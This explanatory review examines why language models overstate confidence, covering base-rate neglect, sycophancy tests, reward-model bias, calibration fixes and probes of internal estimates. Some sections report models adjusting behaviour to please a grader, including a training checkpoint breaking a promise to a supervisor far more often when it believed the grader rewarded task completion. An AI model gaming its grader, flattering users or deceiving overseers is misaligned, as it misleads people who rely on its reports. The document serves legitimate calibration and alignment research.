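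Adding one sentence about the case had a large effect on the models' estimates. Favourable context, such as a founder's ten years in the industry, raised estimates by 13 to 15 points. Unfavourable context, such as a founder who had never run a startup, lowered them by 7 to 10. The difference between favourable and unfavourable context was 20.5 points in GPT-5.4 and 25.8 in Claude Sonnet 4.6, so these models were not ignoring their context in general.

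This is still compatible with base-rate neglect, because the sentences describe the individual case, and that kind of information tends to draw attention away from a base rate. No one knows how far an estimate should move for a founder with ten years of experience, so 13 points may be too much or too little. A different part of the benchmark suggests that the models used evidence unreliably. When prompts presented increasingly strong evidence in one direction, estimates should have risen or fallen steadily. In English, five models' estimates moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of cases.

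The larger response to good news may not reflect optimism, because the sentences were not matched for strength. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) found what seems to be the opposite in medical cases. Signs that a patient was getting worse moved estimates of risk further than matched signs of improvement did. The gap was 4.8 points for subtle evidence and 19.7 for strong evidence, and it remained after a correction for how much room each estimate had to move. The two results are compatible if models raise the probability of the outcome in the question more readily than they lower it, since good news raises an estimate of success and bad news raises an estimate of risk.

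Cho and Koshiyama also warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and told it to correct for this. Its mean estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0% (3.6 points before rounding), a fall they describe as about a third of its Skew of +10.0. But Skew adds the estimates for two questions together, so a fall of 3.6 points in both would lower it by 7.2. A Skew of +10 also implies an average estimate of 55% over the two questions, so the 49.5% must come from a different set of answers. The published figures therefore don't show how much of the Skew the warning removed.

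### Does changing whose plan it is rule out sycophancy?

To test for sycophancy, Cho and Koshiyama changed the person in the scenario from "a person" to either "you" or "a close friend" who asks for advice. Estimates changed by less than 2 points in the two models they report on, and they conclude that sycophancy is not the cause of the bias.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the change gives the model no new reason to please its user. "You are in this situation" puts the model in the scenario, and the close friend is the model's friend. The user doesn't write "I am taking this exam" or express a hope of passing in any of the versions.

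Changing "a person" to "you" tests whether a model is more hopeful about itself than about others. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) uses this contrast and calls the difference optimism bias. In a different task, *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024) found that models learned optimistically from outcomes only when the prompt implied that the models had some control over events.

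The system prompt, about 1,000 tokens placed before every question, made an effect even less likely. It told the models that they were outside observers of other people's situations, which contradicts "you are in this situation". It also told them to estimate each probability regardless of whether the outcome was good or bad, an instruction that may suppress the motive the test was meant to detect.

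The same prompt could also hide context neglect, because it included instructions to pay attention to statistical information and to incorporate any explicit data appropriately. A model that overlooks base rates in ordinary use might well use them after that reminder. Cho and Koshiyama found the same direction of Skew with shorter and longer system prompts, but this doesn't show whether a model would use a base rate without being reminded.

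Skew also can't detect some forms of sycophancy. If a model tried to please by raising its probability of success from 60% to 70% and lowering that of failure from 40% to 30%, Skew would be 0 before and after. If the comparison between "a person", "you" and "a close friend" used Skew, it would have missed this kind of sycophancy.

A better test changes what the user believes or hopes, as *BASIL* did with beliefs. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked recent models for seven forecasts, such as the chance that a treatment that halts Alzheimer's disease will be approved by 2040. They asked each question on its own, then with a user who works in the field and expects early success, and then with one who doubts it. They measured each shift as a share of the largest possible shift in that direction. If the first estimate is 40%, a rise to 46% is a tenth of the possible rise, and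 a fall to 30% is a quarter of the possible fall.

Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini moved their estimates by 1% to 7% of the available room towards the believer, but 22% to 34% towards the sceptic. DeepSeek moved by about half in both directions. In the first three models, the user's opinion was more likely to reduce an estimate than to inflate it. The users claimed expertise, so some of this movement may be reasonable. The seven questions are also not typical, because Phan and colleagues chose questions on which earlier tests had found movement in both directions.

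They also adapted the question about the AI bubble. Models gave lower estimates of the chance that the bubble would burst to a user who planned to invest and so hoped it would last. In an earlier round of testing, every model also lowered its estimate for a short-seller, who would profit if the bubble burst. At least part of the shift must therefore come from something other than agreement with the user's hopes, though all of it would have looked like sycophancy in a test with only the investor. One possibility is that models become more discouraging about any risky plan.

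## Does training for reward make models overconfident?

Most of the prompts in the last three sections tested finished models, and few could have revealed a habit of giving everyone high estimates. To find such a habit, researchers have to look at what graders reward and how a model's confidence changes as it learns from their feedback.

### From a grader's preference to a model's habit

The suspected process starts with people who compare pairs of answers and tend to pick the more assured one. A reward model then learns to predict their choices by giving the preferred answer in each pair a higher score. Its training data show only which answer people picked, not whether they picked it for its assured tone or because it was right. Finally, training makes the language model more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

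This last step can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Training usually maximises the reward minus a penalty, scaled by a number called β, for drifting from the starting model. If two replies differ only in tone and the assured one scores d points higher, the optimal model under this objective multiplies the starting model's odds of the assured reply over the hesitant one by e^(d/β). Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used a β of 0.02 in an experiment from *Reward Bias Substitution*, described below. At that setting, a difference of 0.04 points would raise the share of assured replies from 50% to 88%, although real training usually stops short of this optimum.

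Whether the model becomes overconfident depends on how well the graders can tell right answers from wrong ones. If they reward confidence only in right answers, the model learns to sound sure when it is likely to be right, which improves discrimination. If they reward confidence in all answers alike, the model becomes more confident in all of them, which corresponds to a rise in c in the log-odds equation.

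### Tests that reward guessing

A grader can discourage a model from admitting doubt even if it gives no extra credit for sounding confident. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, so guessing always scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's patches to real software pass a set of tests.

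Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, answering then earns this much on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

A guess's average score is above zero only when its chance of being right, p, is greater than the target, t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a guess with a 20% chance of being right loses 7 points on average.

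This is an argument about incentives rather than an experiment, and it explains guessing better than it explains inflated estimates. A benchmark that only runs the patch gives the same score whether the model adds "this will probably fail" or "this works", so the model has no incentive to write 73% instead of 35%, or the reverse.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people trivia questions with the opening words of an AI's reply and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on answers with plain openings such as "The answer is" almost 90% of the time, about as often as on those with emphatic openings such as "I'm certain it's". When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. A model that has merely learned to leave out its doubts will therefore sound confident to most readers, and its guesses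 can mislead them.

### What reward models score highly

Zhou and colleagues also audited a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by one of 30 common openings. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The reward model therefore penalised both hedging and emphasis relative to plain statements.

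The human choices in the reward model's training datasets showed a similar but much weaker pattern. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphatic wording was also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. By contrast, under the usual formula for reward models, the gap between 4.03 and −1.86 would mean that people prefer the plain version more than 99% of the time. But the replies in the audit broke off before giving an answer, unlike anything the annotators judged, so the exact scores may not apply to complete replies.

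Annotators may have preferred correct answers without disliking hedges. In the same study, nine models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, were right in 32% of their hedged answers and 53% of their emphatic ones. If the training texts were similar, a preference for correct answers would have led annotators to reject hedged answers more often. The reward model could then have learned to treat hedges as a sign of error, which is a reasonable inference but teaches a language model to leave out hedges even when it is uncertain.

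Comparing identical answers removes this problem. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and added a line to each answer stating either high confidence (7 to 10) or low confidence (0 to 3). The reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the high-confidence version, even when people had rejected the answer. This bonus for stated confidence is better evidence for reward-driven optimism than the bias against hedges.

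### Correcting the reward

Leng and colleagues then tried two ways to remove the bias. Both modify PPO, a common algorithm for training language models on rewards.

PPO-M corrects the reward model through further training. It takes a preferred and a rejected answer to the same question and makes two copies of each, one stating high confidence and one stating low confidence. The reward model learns to score the high-confidence copy higher if people preferred the answer, and the low-confidence copy higher if they rejected it.

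PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and corrects its score. It removes the stated confidence from the answer, gets a score r for what is left, and compares r with a running average a of recent scores. If s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the final reward is:

r + 2 × (r − a) × (s − 0.5)

An answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 points if the model stated 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it stated 10%. The signs reverse for an answer one point below average.

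Neither method uses a proper scoring rule. In PPO-C, the reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so the model does best by stating 100% when it expects an above-average score for its answer and 0% when it expects a below-average one. Both methods also depend on human preferences or a reward model's score, which can differ from correctness.

They still reduced overconfidence. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE. This sum equals the model's average confidence if the model is overconfident at every confidence level, and is an upper limit on that average otherwise.

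| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 72% | 0.21 | 0.59 | 93% |
| PPO, never asked for confidence | 76% | 0.17 | 0.58 | 94% |
| PPO, sometimes asked for confidence | 77% | 0.22 | 0.51 | almost 100% |
| PPO-M | 77% | 0.12 | 0.56 | 89% |
| PPO-C | 77% | 0.05 | 0.58 | 82% |

The most informative comparison is between the third and fourth rows. Both models started from the same point and were trained on the same prompts, a quarter of which asked for a confidence score, and they differed only in whether the reward model had been corrected. The model trained with the uncorrected reward model learned to report near-certainty about almost everything, and its AUROC fell close to guessing. Its implied confidence was between 96% and 100% on all six test sets and with both ways of prompting, although its AUROC did not fall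 on every test. This is strong evidence that a biased reward can cause overconfidence.

The results from Leng and colleagues are much weaker evidence that reward training caused the overconfidence in existing models. Before any reward training, Llama 3 8B already had an implied confidence of 86% to 99% on these tests. Ordinary PPO, which didn't ask for confidence scores, raised this by only about one percentage point on average. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but in their figures for this model, expected calibration error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons because accuracy rose more than confidence did.

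The corrections also seem to have lowered confidence in general rather than improved the model's judgement of individual answers. On CommonsenseQA, AUROC was no higher after PPO-M or PPO-C than before reward training. That looks like a fall in c, which the motive explanation predicts when training stops rewarding high estimates. But lowering c would help a model regardless of why its estimates were too high.

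*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) reports that, for long answers containing many claims, rewarding honest probabilities by adding the Brier score to the reward gives a weak and brittle signal. Training compares several answers to the same prompt, and those answers make different claims, so most of the difference in reward comes from the claims and little from how well the confidence fits them. The paper proposes training on pairs of answers that make the same claims but differ in confidence.

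### When a correction moves the problem

Removing one bias from a reward can make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with a recent reward model and subtracted points for long replies, a common way to keep models from becoming wordy. The strongest penalty shortened the average reply from 204 to 170 tokens, but average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%, AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.65, and accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed these problems.

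Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Dropping hedges is an easy way to save words, since reward models tend to score hedges poorly anyway. But the loss of accuracy matters at least as much as the rise in confidence, because a model that gets worse at trivia should become less sure of its answers, and this one became more sure.

Without the length penalty, the same training left stated confidence unchanged. Training for reward therefore doesn't always inflate confidence, even with a learned reward model. But the starting model had already been post-trained, so most of its overconfidence may predate the experiment.

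A correction aimed at confidence could backfire in the same way. If training stops rewarding confident answers, flattery may become the easiest way to score well, and sycophancy would replace reward-driven overconfidence. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can show whether a correction has removed a bias or replaced it with another. They recommend measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together in what the model writes after training. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had worked.

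### Comparing models before and after post-training

Another approach is to compare a base model with the assistant built from it, as Zhou and colleagues did with three versions of GPT-3. The base model and a version trained on example answers used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the version also trained on human preferences did the reverse. This suggests that the preference training caused the change, though the versions may have differed in other ways too.

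Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effect of instruction tuning (their term for all post-training) from that of the chat template, the markers that show whose turn it is. The six base models had an average ECE of 6.2 points. Instruction tuning added 13.1 points, and using the chat template added another 2.7. The effect of instruction tuning ranged from 2 points in Llama 3.1 70B to 32 in Gemma 3 4B.

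These figures come from the probabilities of the four answer letters, which add up to about 100% both before and after tuning. The average confidence per option is therefore always about 25%, and exactly 25% of the options are right. ECE rose because the tuned models put too much probability on one option and too little on the other three. In the log-odds equation, that looks more like an increase in both w and v than a rise in c. It makes a model overconfident in the answer it rates most likely, but doesn't raise its estimates overall.

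When the models had to state a percentage for each option, the average ECE was 39 points in the base models, 55 after instruction tuning and 61 with the chat template. By this measure, most of the error was there before post-training. But a base model only continues text, so the percentage it writes may be only weakly related to the probability it assigns to the answer.

The comparison in OptimismBench is harder to reconcile with a simple story about reward. Cho and Koshiyama measured Skew, the amount by which a model's estimates of success and failure together exceed 100%, in eleven base models and their chat versions:

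| Family | Pairs | Change in Skew after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5 | −5.6 to −16.2 |
| Llama | 4 | +15.2 to +40.9 |
| Gemma | 1 | +53.5 |
| Mistral | 1 | −2.8 |

These changes differ in sign, so the effect of post-training evidently depends on the developer. Some of the numbers are uncertain because only about 60% of the answers from the two largest Llama base models were usable, and only 11% of those from the Mistral base model. But each of the five Qwen pairs had more than 90% usable answers, so the fall in that family is fairly reliable.

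Skew can also change separately from overconfidence about answers. Both studies included a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. After post-training, its Skew fell from +0.4 to −15.5, while the ECE of its stated percentages in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' test rose from 45 to 65 points. A general tendency to write higher numbers would have raised both measures.

### Why a change after post-training need not show a motive

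Post-training changes much more than the incentive to sound sure. In Laubrock's experiment on German texts, most models gave a stated base rate too little weight before post-training and too much weight afterwards. A change like that can raise confidence without any motive. Suppose that w rises from 0.5 to 1.5 and the case itself offers no evidence. The stated estimate then changes as follows:

| Base rate | Estimate before (w = 0.5) | Estimate after (w = 1.5) |
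|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67% | 89% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% |

A researcher who tested only tasks that usually succeed would see confidence jump by 22 points and might attribute the increase to the reward. Tasks that usually fail would show the opposite. Running the crossed design from earlier on both versions of the model can separate these effects and show whether post-training changed c and m or only the weights.

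A stronger test would be to train several copies of one model with rewards that differ only in how they score confidence. The comparison between PPO-M and PPO with the original reward model comes close, but the test questions contained no base rates, so the results can't show whether w also changed.

Experiments also have to test the rewards separately. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a reward that adds a bonus for words such as "certainly" and "definitely" to a larger reward for sycophancy. If a model is trained on the sum, we can't tell which part made it overconfident. Training one copy of the model on each reward, and a third on both, would separate reward-driven optimism from deference to the user.

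### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Comparing rewards shows where a habit came from, but not whether the model is still adjusting its estimates to what it thinks a grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for this kind of adjustment, which it calls reward-seeking, by changing what the model believes its grader rewards and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

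Højmark and colleagues train the model further on invented news articles, memos and research papers that treat the grader's preference as an established fact. If the prompt simply stated the preference, a capable model might not believe it, or might recognise the statement as a test and do what it predicts the testers want to see. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports about 4,600 documents for each party's preference.

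Instilling one belief isn't enough. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and starts to use it, it may have concluded that users like that style too. In early trials, models did make such inferences. The researchers therefore set the grader against another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants style A and users want style B, and a second copy learns the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the two copies:

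gap = logit(rate of A when the grader wants A) − logit(rate of A when the grader wants B)

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, it failed for the version trained to please users, and the researchers attribute this to that version's weak training.

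They then applied the method to four stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3, without safety training. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader on coding style. The gap changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and the leadership. This comparison is a control for the possibility that later versions might simply be better at absorbing documents, which would have widened all the gaps.

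They found a larger effect on honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its work only by breaking the promise. An early version broke it in 40% of cases when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and in 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2.

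These results show that training for reward can make a model's behaviour depend on what it believes about its grader, but they come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. A small gap would also be hard to interpret, because the documents may not have changed the model's beliefs or the model may not have recalled them at the right moment.

### A proposed test for stated confidence

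Højmark and colleagues tested coding style and honesty, not confidence, so applying their method to stated estimates is a proposal. One copy of a model would read documents in which the grader gives high marks for high estimates, right or wrong, while users prefer cautious ones. A second copy would read the reverse. Both would then estimate the chance that the same patches work, with a base rate of either 10% or 60% in the prompt. With evidence that has an LR of 2, the right answers are 18% and 75%, and three pure causes would give these estimates:

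| Cause | Base rate 10%, grader likes high estimates | Base rate 10%, grader likes caution | Base rate 60%, grader likes high estimates | Base rate 60%, grader likes caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete neglect (w = 0) | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Fixed habit (c = 0.85) | 34% | 34% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Reward-seeking (a shift of 0.85 either way) | 34% | 9% | 87.5% | 56% |

The documents must not mention how often models succeed, because that would give the model a base rate. They should also say that the grader's scores don't depend on whether an estimate turns out to be right. Otherwise, the model might conclude that high estimates score well because they are usually correct, and raising its own would then be a reasonable use of evidence. Documents that set users against the leadership would again show how much of the change comes from simply reading about confidence.

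The test could also detect motivated neglect. The motive would be causing neglect of the low base rate if the copy that believes its grader favors high estimates gave less weight to the 10% base rate than the other copy did, but the same weight to the 60% one.

A gap of zero would not rule out reward as the cause of overconfidence, because a habit learned through reward may persist when the model expects no reward. The Llama model that learned to claim near-certainty about everything might go on doing so whatever it believed about its grader. Running the test at several stages of training would help identify such a habit. If c rises during training while the gap stays at zero, the model has probably learned a fixed habit, and changing its beliefs about the grader won't correct it. If the gap grows as well, at least part of the model's confidence depends on what it thinks will score well.

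## Does the model hold a better estimate internally than the one it states?

A model that states 73% may hold a lower, more accurate estimate internally, or it may have no better estimate. Knowing which would help to distinguish motivated overconfidence from context neglect. A motive to please could inflate the stated figure without changing the internal estimate, while neglect of the base rate should distort both. Researchers usually use a probe to check for a better internal estimate.

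### How a probe works

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, h, for every token. To build a probe for success, researchers let the model attempt many tasks, record h at a chosen layer and position, and note whether each attempt worked (y = 1) or failed (y = 0). They then fit a logistic regression:

logit(p) = u·h + u₀

Here, p is the probe's estimate that the attempt worked, u holds one weight for each number in h, and u₀ is a constant. Training chooses the weights that minimise this quantity:

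average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖u‖²

The first part penalises estimates far from the outcome, and the second penalises large weights, with λ setting how strongly. The language model itself doesn't change. To read a quantity such as a base rate, researchers use a linear regression instead.

Because h contains thousands of numbers, a probe can fit its training data by coincidence, so researchers test it on held-out tasks. All attempts at one task must go in the same set, either training or test. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) splits by question because activations from the same chain of reasoning are strongly correlated. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports that breaking this rule inflated the results of one of Kirin's earlier papers. Choosing the layer with the best test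 score also overstates the probe's performance, so *Why2Speak* (2026) chooses the layer using only the training data.

Another control is to shuffle the labels, so that each task gets a random outcome, and retrain the probe. It should then do no better than guessing. When Laubrock did this with probes for telling human-written text from AI-written text, the average AUROC fell to 0.50.

The third control is a classifier given only the text. If it does as well as the probe, the probe may be detecting little more than the wording. On Laubrock's short chat messages, a classifier using word frequencies had an AUROC of about 0.89, compared with a median of about 0.83 for the probes. Some of these probes also failed on new material, as those trained on newspaper articles in the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models tended to rank the chat messages in the wrong order, with low scores where they should have been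 high.

### What the patterns would mean

Three quantities are worth probing for: the base rate in the prompt, the chance of success, and the answer the user or grader favours. The table lists what each result would suggest and what else could produce it.

| Result | Natural reading | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| The probe can't read the base rate | The model didn't encode it | The probe is too simple, or looks at the wrong layer or position |
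| The probe can read the base rate, but changing it doesn't change the estimate | The model encoded it and didn't use it | The model judged it irrelevant, or a motive caused the neglect |
| The internal estimate is sound and the stated one is too high | Something distorts the report, such as a motive | A habit of writing high numbers, or a probe that corrects the estimate itself |
| Both estimates are equally high | The model neglected the base rate | Training for reward raised both |
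| The probe can read the favoured answer | The model encoded what the user or grader wants | None, but this doesn't show that the preference changed the estimate |

### Is the base rate there, and does the model use it?

No published study appears to have trained a probe to read a base rate stated in the prompt. Laubrock included base rates in the prompts but measured only how the answers changed. Two other experiments come close.

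Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave small open models a value to remember, such as "KEY1 = [apple]", followed by filler text and a competing value for a second key, then asked for the first value. With filler passages of 256 tokens, a probe could still identify the right word in 74% of the cases where Qwen2.5-3B gave the wrong one, against about 2% by chance. They call such information "present but not used". With passages of 1,024 tokens, the model got none of 400 questions right, but it got 399 right when the prompt repeated the value near the question. A base rate could get lost in a long prompt in the same way, although the model would have to weigh it against other evidence, not just repeat it.

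Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, probed for a prior that the model has to infer. In their task, a model recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds and is then shown which one the user prefers. The earlier choices provide a prior about what the user values, such as a low price. They mainly compared two versions of Gemma 2 9B, one trained to imitate an ideal Bayesian reasoner and the other trained on the users' actual choices.

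Probes could read the prior in both versions, though more accurately in the first. The researchers then changed the activations to insert a different prior. The first version gave the recommendation implied by the new prior with 77% accuracy, averaged equally over cases where the recommendation should and shouldn't change. The second version's accuracy was 52%, close to chance. Yet the second version had apparently encoded information that it didn't fully use. When the researchers put its decoded prior into the ideal reasoner's formula, the recommendations agreed with the ideal ones 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the model's own.

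Part of the failure came from the inserted prior itself, because inserting the first version's prior into the second raised accuracy from 52% to 61%. The results also illustrate the general objection that probes can find information the model never uses. Probes could still read the prior in the first version's upper layers, but changing it there no longer affected the recommendations.

A probe's failure to find a better estimate is also weak evidence that the model lacks one. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers steered a model's output by adding a vector to its activations. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though three decoding methods had all failed to read the answer. Changing the base rate in the prompt is a useful check. If the model's stated estimate also changes, the model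 must have encoded the base rate, even if the probe didn't find it.

### How far internal and stated estimates differ

By 2023, researchers had reported that a model's activations can reveal whether a statement is true even when its answer doesn't. Laubrock found a recent example with negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes separated true from false statements almost perfectly in every model, but the answers of several base models did not. Post-training improved the answers in this case, so it doesn't always make models worse at reporting what they encode.

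In July 2026, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, compared stated probabilities with probes for whether a forecast would prove correct. They tested Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained by reinforcement learning to forecast news events, and two general models from the GLM family:

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
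| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

Eternis-Forecaster's stated estimates were too high mainly at the top of the scale. When it stated about 93%, it was right 70% of the time.

The probe's lower ECE does not establish that the model has a sound internal estimate. If the activations contained no information about success, the best probe would give every task the average success rate of its training data. Its ECE on similar tasks would be close to zero, even though its estimate came only from the training labels.

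AUROC is more informative than ECE here because adding a constant to every estimate can't improve it. The probe for Eternis-Forecaster had no better AUROC than the stated estimates, so correcting those estimates with the same training data might have closed the gap in ECE. The evidence is stronger for GLM-4.5-Air. Its probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of the stated estimates (95% interval 0.07 to 0.15), even after Sarfati and colleagues removed cases in which the model had already written a probability in its reasoning. The activations evidently contained information about accuracy that the stated estimates left out, but the probe may have combined separate pieces of that information into an estimate the model never formed.

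Testing a probe on a different set of tasks from the one it was trained on, where the success rate may differ, gives better evidence about calibration. Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe on a standard set of mathematics problems and tested it on recent problems from two American competitions, the AMC and the AIME. For the original Qwen3-8B, the probe's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.083, compared with 0.270 for the best alternative, a corrected token probability. For a version of the model trained to state calibrated confidence, however, the corrected stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe, at 0.125 against 0.143.

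In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) used probes to predict accuracy and stated confidence from the same activations. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probes explained 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence. The two sets of probe weights were almost at right angles, with a cosine below 0.04. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs but fails to use it when it states its confidence.

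This happened in a base model, before post-training, so such a gap can arise without reward-driven optimism. The two signals may still be related even though the probes' weights are at right angles, because the activations that the probes read may vary together. When Miao and Ungar instead compared average activations for high and low values, the cosine was as high as 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and as low as −0.63 when it also solved the problem. The apparent relationship therefore depends on the method and the prompt.

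Other results vary widely. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, while probes on the same questions reach an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8. A habit of writing high numbers would explain such uniform answers at least as well as a motive. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), probes explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. A model can therefore have a clear internal signal of confidence that poorly predicts whether it is right.

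Token probabilities are a poor substitute for a probe. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), Gemma 3 4B was right 16% of the time, and its expected calibration error was 0.78 for stated confidence and 0.50 for token probabilities. The token probabilities were better calibrated than the stated confidence, but still very poorly calibrated.

### Probes for an agent's success

Predicting whether an agent will succeed is closer to the coding example. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, September 2026) tested three open coding models of 6.7 to 14 billion parameters on 200 tasks in Bash (a command language), 1,014 database queries in SQL and 971 Python problems. Agents had up to ten turns per task and saw the result of each command.

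Their main probe averages the activations at the end of each action, compresses them to 64 numbers and fits a logistic regression. A second method measures how the activations change from step to step. They compared both with the agent's average token probability and with a classifier that uses 48 features of how the token probabilities change during the task. These are the AUROCs for the largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B:

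| Tasks | Success rate | Average token probability | Token-probability features | Changes in activations | Main probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bash | 33.5% | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| SQL | 71.3% | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Python | 51.0% | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

In all nine combinations of model and task type, one of the two activation-based methods had the highest AUROC, beating the better token-probability method by 0.03 to 0.14. Mammen and colleagues didn't compare the probes with stated estimates, so these results don't show whether the probes do better than what the agents would have said about their own chances.

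For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on Bash tasks, the corrected token probability had the best ECE of the four methods, 0.006, but its AUROC of 0.48 was slightly worse than guessing.

It is also unclear how much the main probe depends on the model's own assessment. When a command fails, the error message enters the agent's context, and the agent's later activations will probably reflect it. A classifier given only the commands and their results might predict success as well as the probe does, but Mammen and colleagues didn't include one.

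### Is the probe only reading difficulty?

A probe that predicts a model's success may only be recognising hard tasks. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (February 2026), Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues probed five model configurations before the models had written anything. On competition mathematics problems, the rank correlation between the probe's estimate and the true value was 0.83 to 0.87 for difficulty to human students, but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate.

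The probes for success predicted failures better than the human difficulty ratings did, so they seem to have detected information specific to the model. They also did better than a classifier that saw only the words of the question. But the probes predicted less well when models reasoned for longer. As GPT-OSS-20B went from low to high reasoning effort, its success rate rose from 87% to 92%, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The model's activations before a long chain of reasoning may contain less information about whether it will succeed.

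Kirin tested the objection more directly with Ouro-RLTT, a small model that runs its layers four times for each token. The probe read the first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic questions, before the model had stated an answer. On one set of questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.76, against 0.52 for token probabilities. But on a second set, token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question, such as proof depth, did as well as the probe.

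Kirin then compared right and wrong answers to the same question, so that difficulty couldn't explain a difference. The probe gave the right answer the higher estimate in 74% of 73 pairs, so its estimates reflected more than difficulty. But a classifier given only the text reached 75%, so the same information was in the visible reasoning. On school mathematics problems, and in a related model, the probe's results on such pairs were too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

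This objection weakens the claim that a model has internal information about whether a particular attempt has worked, but it matters less for separating neglect from motive. A good estimate should take difficulty into account, and an internal estimate based entirely on difficulty could still be lower than the one the model states.

### Probes for motivated reasoning

In *Catching rationalization in the act* (March 2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes to look for the influence of a favoured answer. They gave three models (Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B) multiple-choice questions from four test sets, first without a hint and then with a hint for each option in turn. The hint was a claim that an expert had chosen the option, an earlier reply in which the model seemed to have chosen it, or a tag in the prompt that marked it as correct.

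Mirtaheri and Belkin call a response motivated if the model switches to the hinted option, resistant if it keeps its original answer, and aligned if it would have chosen the hinted option anyway. Motivated and aligned responses both give the hinted answer, so telling them apart requires knowing what the model would have answered without the hint. For the expert and tag hints, Mirtaheri and Belkin excluded responses whose written reasoning mentioned the hint.

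The researchers trained nonlinear probes on activations from just before and just after the written reasoning. These mostly did better than linear probes. The researchers compared them with a monitor, GPT-5-nano, which read the prompt, the reasoning and the final answer.

The early probes were about as good as the monitor at separating motivated from aligned responses, even though they ran before the model had written any reasoning. The later probes did better than the monitor, clearly in Qwen and Gemma and by a smaller margin in Llama. When the early probes also had to distinguish motivated responses from resistant ones, their average AUROCs were between 0.65 and 0.82, which is above chance but too low to identify individual cases reliably.

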